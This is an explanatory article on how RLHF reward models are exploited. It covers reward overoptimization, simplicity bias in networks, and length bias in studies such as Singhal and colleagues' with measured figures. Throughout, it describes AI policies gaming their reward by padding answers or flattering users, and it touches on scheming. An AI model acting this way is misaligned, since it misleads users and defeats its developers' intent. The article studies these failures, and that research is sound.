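# Length bias and sycophancy as simple exploits of human-preference reward models

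## How human preferences become a reward that can be exploited

AI chat assistants tend to write more than a question needs and to agree with their users. Researchers trace much of both tendencies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that merely continues text into one whose answers people like. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Length bias* is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers above shorter ones of the same quality. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Added length or sycophancy can raise an answer's score without making the answer better.

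### From comparisons to a score

Developers rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats preference data as a proxy for a reward that people cannot specify.

The process starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers first. The result is the *base policy*. ("Policy" is the field's word for a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.)

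In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. To collect comparisons, they showed hired labelers a post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these judgments. To keep quality high, they gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

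The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number for each answer. To fit that number to the comparisons, developers assume a rule that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. A difference of 3 would give 95 in 100, and a difference of zero an even split. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeler's choice. In the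 example that is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B, so a choice the network considered unlikely changes it much more than one it expected.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so comparisons can determine the reward for a given prompt only up to a constant. A more troublesome ambiguity, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, and collecting more data does not necessarily settle which is right. If the better answer in nearly every pair is also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length will fit the comparisons about equally well.

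Reward models can still make fine distinctions. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to existing summaries, and their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of humans. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The model was close to a human judge on ordinary summaries, but training does not restrict the policy to producing summaries like these.

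### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model in place, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective also includes a charge for moving away from the base policy:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this expression x is the prompt, y the answer and π the policy in training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the base policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under the base policy, averaged over the answers π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a larger β means weaker optimization. According to Stiennon and colleagues,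 the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the base policy would never give still has zero probability. But a rare answer whose reward is only slightly higher than the others' can get almost all the probability if β is small enough. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

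A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three answers with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has in abundance, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the base policy gives them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, the formula yields the following:

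| β | Answer 1 (good) | Answer 2 (mediocre) | Answer 3 (bad, high score) | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 0.599 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 5% | 12% | 0.616 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 79% | under 1% | 21% | 0.624 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 58% | under 1% | 42% | 0.628 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 15% | under 1% | 85% | 0.637 | 0.48 |

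At first, optimizing the reward eliminates the mediocre answer, as the developers hoped. After that, the only way to raise the reward is to shift from the good answer to the bad one, which scores 0.02 higher.

Nobody can list every answer a real model might give, but a simple approximation describes the early part of optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under weak optimization any trait of the answers shifts in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured on answers from the base policy. A trait that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. For a given difference in average score, the shift is largest when the base policy is equally likely to show the trait or not, and small when it almost never shows the trait.

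Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely actual training follows the theory in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered reward models in controlled ways, computed the covariances in advance, and then did 54 training runs on a small open model. The covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they gave a consistent forecast, and accounted for 82% of the size of the response. The exact optimum was a less accurate predictor, because the response levelled off at about half of what the value of β implied, as if something else were also limiting the policy. The formula is therefore a good guide to which behaviours will grow, but it probably overestimates how much they will grow.

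### Pressure without reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering β. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 4.5 for N = 256, so even heavy selection stays fairly close to the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that for a given average reward, best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality, though reinforcement learning moved further from the base policy to reach that reward.

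Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can lead to different exploits, because best-of-N can only pick from what the base policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can build up a habit over many steps. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a policy's unearned reward came from heavy formatting, such as headers and bullet points. The share was zero under best-of-N, but under reinforcement learning with one of the paper's reward models, it rose to 35% by the end of training.

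Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β · log(π*/π_base) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss trains the policy directly, raising the probability of the answers people chose relative to the ones they rejected. The reward is still implicit in the policy's probabilities, and any biases in the comparisons directly affect it.

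### When a higher score means a worse answer

An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises the measured reward without a matching gain in what the developers intended, like the third answer in the table. *Overoptimization* is optimizing the learned reward so far that true quality falls while the score still rises, as in the table's lower rows. It is easy to confuse with overfitting. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer matches what users want.

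In a classic 2020 demonstration, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. They asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. As the penalties weakened, predicted approval kept rising, but actual approval rose only under light optimization and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

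The most heavily optimized summaries are strange. Whatever the post was about, they say that somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", and they end with "pls halp". They usually still convey the rough gist of the post. Another test in the same study may help explain the ending. The researchers took good summaries of posts whose writers were not asking for advice and added the question "What should I do?" Their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the reward model had presumably learned to favor such questions, which did no harm on ordinary summaries but gave the policy something to exploit. This is a guess, since the reward model in this test was not necessarily the one used to train the policy that wrote the strange summaries.

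Human judgments are expensive, and the 2020 curve was based on only a handful of policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at a larger scale by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. For best-of-N it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and a and b are constants fitted to the data. They chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. Somewhat surprisingly, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at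 a given KL divergence, and acted much like stopping the training early.

Later work has found the same pattern outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports it in DPO and two related methods. With loose KL constraints, the models often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on a written checklist of criteria. On medical questions, an independent quality score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

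True quality does not always fall, though. In the experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, it levelled off and stayed roughly level, even though between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward reflected no gain in quality. They credit the KL penalty, and a small decline appeared when they loosened it fivefold. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as optimization pressure grows, including steady improvement and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why an imperfect reward need not do any harm. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so no amount of selection will hurt. The damage comes from errors that correlate with something the policy can easily produce more of.

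Such errors have two possible sources. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the labels were correct by construction, so all the error came from small reward models copying the gold reward model imperfectly, and more data reduced it. Human labelers add a second source of error because they sometimes choose an answer that only looks better. Gao and colleagues mention this problem but leave it out of their setup. If a labeler favors answers that agree with them, collecting more of their labels trains the reward model to reproduce that bias more accurately.

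Padding an answer and agreeing with the user are both very simple exploits, and researchers draw opposite lessons from that. Optimists argue that neural network training favours simple solutions, so the exploits it finds will be mild ones like these, and elaborate schemes for fooling the grader are too complicated to arise. Pessimists argue that training finds these exploits because of the same preference for simplicity, since agreeing with someone is easier than working out whether they are right. The two sides disagree about whether the intended behaviour or the exploit is simpler for a network to learn, and whether a model that has learned many small exploits goes on to pursue reward in general.

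## What it means for an exploit to be simple

Researchers call the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions *simplicity bias*, but they use "simple" in at least five senses. Length and agreement score quite differently on them.

### Five meanings of "simple"

In the most theoretical sense, a function is simple if it has a short description. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. By this measure, response length is about as simple as a property of text can be. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) extracts it by counting characters. A program that detected agreement would have to work out what the user believes and what the answer asserts, then compare them.

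The gap in complexity between agreement and length shrinks if the exploit can use concepts the network already represents. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. He also argues that once a network represents a concept, acting on it probably adds very little complexity. A pretrained language model has presumably learned to track the opinions of the people whose text it predicts, so agreement could be nearly as simple for it to encode as length.

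Other researchers call a function simple if gradient descent learns it early. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect this to description length. They estimate a rule's description length from the extra loss a network incurs before it has learned the rule, so a rule that takes few examples to learn counts as short. However, a rule that is easy to describe can still be hard to learn. A pattern that alternates between yes and no many times has a simple description, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, note that gradient-based training can fail on such patterns.

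In a third sense, a feature is simple if it can be read as one direction in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, so that a weighted sum of those numbers recovers the feature. The top layer of a reward model is a weighted sum, so such a feature can enter the score without further computation. It may also be possible to subtract the feature, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests linear corrections based on this idea.

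Carlsmith warns against calling a behaviour "simple" just because the base policy already does it often. If "simple" means "probable beforehand", simple behaviours have a head start by definition, and saying so explains nothing. For example, with a thousand equally likely murder suspects, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason alone. How common a behaviour is still matters, though. Shapira and colleagues proved that under weak optimization, a trait shifts most when the base policy shows it about half the time. The base policy's answers always vary in length, and they probably include both agreement and disagreement when a user states an opinion.

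Finally, a behaviour can be cheap to carry out, as agreement is. Padding takes no skill either, but every added word takes computing time.

| Meaning of "simple" | Length | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short to describe | Yes, a count is enough | Long from scratch, perhaps short for a pretrained model |
| Learned early | Probably very early | Probably later, unless pretraining has supplied the concept |
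| One direction in the activations | Plausible | Plausible, but has to be measured |
| Common in the base policy | Yes, answers vary in length | Probably, when the user states a view |
| Cheap to carry out | Easy, but costs words | Yes, cheaper than checking the claim |

Several of these entries are guesses, but the table shows that the exploits have no single ranking by simplicity, because length is simpler to describe while agreement is simpler to execute.

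The meanings of "simple" also apply to different networks. Description length, speed of learning and directions in the activations mostly help explain which features a reward model uses, while the base policy's habits and the effort a behaviour takes help explain what the policy ends up doing. Nearly all the classic experiments on simplicity bias study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and are much more like reward models than like policies.

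### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

Part of the bias exists before training starts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. They set its parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function each setting computed. The functions' probabilities varied by an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, and according to the formula they fitted, the most common function accounts for about 1% of the samples. If all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice.

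The common functions were all simple, as judged by how well a compression method could shrink the list of their outputs. This agrees with an upper bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the upper bound on P(f) by the same factor.

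*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the bound predicts that any strong bias should be towards simplicity, but does not explain why networks are biased. Not every simple function has a high probability. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), random deep networks produce functions that hardly react to large changes in the input, which excludes some functions that are simple by other measures. A likely example is parity, which answers yes if the number of ones in the input is even. It takes one line to state, but flipping any single bit of the input reverses the answer.

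Networks are trained before use, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, checked whether the bias found with random parameters survives training. For each of several tasks, including judging the sentiment of movie reviews, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks from random starting points until each got every training example right. They counted how often each set of predictions on new examples appeared, then estimated how often it would appear if they drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training data. The two frequencies correlated strongly. Most of the bias in gradient descent therefore seems to come from the way parameters map to functions, although the choice of optimizer and settings made small differences.

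That study could not show what would happen with a weaker bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found a type of network whose simplicity bias weakens when its random parameters come from a wider range. The researchers trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased networks made many more mistakes than the strongly biased ones when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased networks also typically settled on a function simpler than the true one.

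This work gives optimists considerable support, because training almost never finds the enormous number of strange functions that fit any training set. But the last result gives pessimists a reason to worry. If "give the answer that is most useful" is a complex function and the training data cover only part of it, a strong simplicity bias could lead the network to learn a simpler function that agrees with it on the training examples.

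### When an easy cue and a hard one both fit

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. Every star in the training set was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified the training images by shape, position or number of white pixels. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

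The network could not have learned from the training pictures that people intended it to use shape. Position was the easy cue for this architecture, but a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used it. So what counts as simple depends on the network as well as the data.

Shah and colleagues tested how strongly neural networks rely on simple features. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two categories. Every coordinate of their data predicted the category perfectly, but one needed only a single straight cut while the others needed several. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference.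 The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained on images of a handwritten zero or one above a photo of a car or truck likewise used only the digit.

The networks could learn the complex features, and did when the researchers removed the simple one. In one experiment, the simple feature predicted the category only 95% of the time, while the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong. The datasets were artificial, built to separate the features cleanly, whereas in text most features overlap.

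A small calculation shows how this can happen in a reward model. Suppose the model compares two answers using only how much longer and how much better the first is than the second. Let y be +1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 if the rater chose the second. In the training data, the chosen answer is always both longer and better, and the length difference is always three times the quality difference, so every input is (3y, y). The model is linear, so it multiplies the length difference by one weight and the quality difference by another, adds the results, and picks the first answer if the total is positive.

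Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a positive multiple of y times the input. That is y · (3y, y) = (3, 1) for every pair, because y² is always 1. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio 3:1, and after training they are (3c, c) for some positive number c. On a typical pair where the first answer wins, the total is:

3c · 3 + c · 1 = 9c + c = 10c

Length supplies 90% of the total. For a pair in which the first answer is better but shorter, (−3, 1), the total is −9c + c = −8c, so the model picks the worse answer. If c is 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better answer only a 2% chance of being preferred. No training example counted against relying on length, and a model that used quality alone would have fitted the same data perfectly.

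In this example, length and quality have equally short descriptions, since each is one number. Length has more influence on the score only because its numbers are larger. If length varied only as much as quality, the weights would be equal, and the model would give both responses the same score when length and quality differed by equal amounts in opposite directions. The weights also depend on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice for training language models, rescales the updates to each weight separately, which would make the two weights equal here. Length would then supply 75% of the score, and the model would still get (−3, 1) wrong.

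A few conflicting pairs in the training data would change the outcome. If raters also saw (−3, 1) and chose the better answer, any linear model that fitted all the data would have to weight quality more than three times as heavily as length, and with enough training gradient descent would move towards using quality alone. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that linear models are fairly unbiased when neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so that the two sometimes conflict. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units made the models biased, and the bias grew with depth. These networks could rely mainly on a feature that was less predictive but larger in scale. The linear example therefore overstates the bias of linear models trained on data with such conflicts and probably understates that of deep networks.

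More data can also lead a network to abandon a shortcut. Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five, and coloured the digits so that colour was an easier but less reliable clue than shape. The networks used colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. In the compression theory, a network should adopt a complex rule only once the rule prevents enough errors to make up for its longer description, so the switch should come earlier if the shortcut makes more mistakes. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

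In another version of the task from the same work, the images carried a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the shape, but those trained on a lot of data learned the watermark. More data moves a network towards whatever predicts the labels best, which may not be what the developers intended.

### Evidence from language models and reward models

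The evidence for language is more indirect. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, share the simplicity bias. Many features can help predict the same text, from memorized phrases to meaning, and the paper interprets low loss as a sign that the model has found the easiest one. Its method identifies easy examples by how quickly a small model's loss on them falls, and gives the harder ones more weight in training.

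Preference data contain easy cues. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference pairs in which one language model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. For some pairs of models, length alone was enough to tell the two apart. For two other pairs, the researchers fitted a basic classifier to formatting features such as bold text, excluding length. Given one answer from each model, the classifier would rank them correctly 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other. Training on data like these can improve a model's fit to the preferences without teaching it anything about what makes an answer good.

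A reward model can pick up such a cue quickly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a control experiment in which a reward model trains on pairs in which the more polite answer is chosen. The polite answers also happened to be 29% longer and to contain 37% more hedges (phrases like "I think" that express uncertainty). Although the training was not meant to teach hedging, the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The model already tracked length before this training, with a correlation of 0.34.

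None of these studies repeats Shah and colleagues' experiment using a reward model and two features, one easy and one hard, that predict human choices equally well. The studies show that easy cues exist in the data and that reward models learn them, but not how strongly a large pretrained model favours the easy cue over the intended one. Pretraining might weaken this preference considerably, since, as Marty and colleagues suggest, a pretrained network has already done part of the learning that complex features require.

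### Three routes by which an exploit enters

Even a strong simplicity bias would explain only some exploits, because they can enter a policy by three different routes.

An exploit can arise because the raters themselves reward it, for example by reliably choosing flattering answers over accurate ones. Any learner that fits their choices well will then reward flattery too, whether or not it prefers simplicity. The raters may have been taking a shortcut, because judging tone is easier than checking facts, but that shortcut comes from people rather than from network training. Simplicity bias could matter here only by affecting when a network learns the raters' error. The watermark experiment suggests that a network might learn a simple error early and a complicated one only after seeing a great deal of data.

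The exploit can also come from ambiguity. Raters reward something else that usually accompanies the exploited feature, and the comparisons do not show which of the two they care about. The two-feature example and the pictures of stars and moons are both ambiguous in this way, and here simplicity bias does select the exploit. However, it selects only the feature, while the labels determine whether a feature such as length counts for or against an answer. *One Bias After Another* reports that some state-of-the-art reward models penalize verbosity.

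To tell these two routes apart, researchers can show people pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while the reward models favoured it (+0.36).

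The preference data used to train all four reward models made an exploit possible. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have done so because well-organized answers are often better in other ways, so their preference looks more like ambiguity than rater error.

For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or a little less, as we would expect if they had learned a real human preference. But their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of the individual pairs, so they had not learned it very precisely. The comparison is also weakened because the people who judged these pairs were not the ones who labelled the training data, and because people more easily notice and resent a feature when it is the only difference between two answers.

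On the remaining route, the policy writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In the two-feature example, the two answers in a training pair never differed in length by more than 3 units. If the policy writes an answer 30 units longer than the alternative but no better, its advantage is 3c · 30 = 90c, nine times that of an ordinary good answer. Raters would surely have objected to answers that long if they had seen any.

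Simplicity bias is also a plausible explanation for the length exploit. A straight line is simpler than a curve that levels off at some sensible length, so a network biased toward simple functions might keep rewarding extra words far beyond the range of its data. This explanation is much less plausible for outputs like the "pls halp" summaries that Stiennon and colleagues obtained, because a reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar text in all sorts of irregular ways, and optimization will find whichever errors raise the reward.

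One test for this route is to keep retraining the reward on the policy's latest answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) does this with a reward learned from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words) when the researchers froze the reward, but only from 553 to 648 when they kept updating it. Most of the growth therefore depended on the policy moving away from the data used to train a fixed reward. Ambiguity probably contributed too, since in a separate test the researchers identified length as a shortcut in a frozen reward that used only length and topic.

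Length may enter by all three routes. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that annotators do favour the longer answer on some prompts, that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that RLHF turns a slight skew in the data into a much larger one in the policy. Annotators' preference for longer answers could explain the slight skew, but probably not how much it grows.

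## Longer answers

Length is the easiest exploit to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. Longer answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement in one of their three settings.

### Splitting the reward gain

Each setting used comparisons from a different source. WebGPT contains 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions that people judged. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The researchers used 100,000 of its pairs. For RLCD, a language model wrote 40,000 pairs of chat replies, with prompts that steered one reply towards being helpful and the other towards being unhelpful, so no person judged them.

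Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy for each setting, starting from 7-billion-parameter models. The average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The researchers grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, estimates how much reward the policy gained without writing longer answers. The rest of the gain came from longer answers.

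| Setting | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length | Same share, larger β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as the base policy's, so few length bins held enough answers from both. A second run with β three times as large kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%, which is still small. On Stack, the base policy's answers were already close to the maximum length, so the trained policy had to find other ways to raise the reward, which may be why the share there is so much higher.

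The part of the reward gain attributed to length also includes real improvements, though. One WebGPT prompt was a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate. The base policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then explained at length why a magnet wouldn't work for the other three mixtures. Some of the extra reward was presumably for the correct answer, but this method attributes any gain that comes with a longer answer to length.

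### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about quality:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. A group of OpenAI models set up to imitate human annotators chose the length-trained policy over the base policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with real reward models scored 58%, 58% and 63%.

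A preference for long answers among the judges cannot fully explain why the length-trained policy did well. When the researchers drew eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest, the result was longer than the length-trained policy's answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but it won only 48% and 52% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run also made answers much longer in those two settings but lowered win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy can lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. If they are right, rewarding length alone improved the answers because the base policy naturally writes longer answers by including more content. The reward models did no better than a plain length count, despite being trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

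### Why the reward model gets the blame

The researchers first tried to stop answers from growing longer during reinforcement learning. They strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and discarded answers above a length limit. On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the original 100. The reward was always lower than in the ordinary run. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack, and discarding long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD. Length still accounted for a similar share of any reward the policy gained, so the problem seemed to be the reward itself.

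They then looked at the comparisons and the reward models trained on them. The correlations below are between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
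| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Always picking the longer answer on WebGPT would be right 55.7% of the time, and the reward model was only about six points more accurate than that. "Balancing" means discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model was then barely more accurate than chance. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the base policy, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

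To see how the reward models had come to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the model hardly learned them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer. The model apparently learned to use length from a small number of easy pairs, and the rest were too noisy or too difficult for it to learn much else. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly relied on a simple feature, but their data also contained complex features that predicted the category perfectly. Nobody knows how well any feature of an answer could predict the human choices in Singhal and colleagues' data.

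Reward models do not always favour length. Singhal and colleagues trained one on comparisons of which answer was more harmless, and its reward correlated with length at about −0.3. The policy trained on it did not produce longer answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the labels favoured shorter answers.

### Weaker correlations and a different training method

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reported much lower correlations. For three reward models trained on dialogues that people had compared for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length ranged from about 0.18 to 0.39. Even 0.39 means that length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in reward, though the paper describes the relationship as strong. Including harmlessness may have lowered the correlations. They were still enough to make a policy's answers grow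 longer throughout training. In a separate experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, removing the KL penalty made the summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 judged them worse. Because summaries are supposed to be short, the extra length was almost certainly an exploit.

DPO lengthens answers too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of human comparisons in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

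Park and colleagues then examined the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the policy wrote. They conclude that the policy was exploiting a reward that was inaccurate on unfamiliar text.

However, some of that correlation probably arises because the implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. For text the policy writes itself, each term in the sum is zero or positive on average, because its average is β times a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to accumulate more reward whatever the policy has learned. This need not hold for answers taken from a dataset. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's training objective is itself sensitive to length. Its modified version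 of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40%. Some of the growth in length under DPO may therefore come from the algorithm rather than from the raters or simplicity bias.

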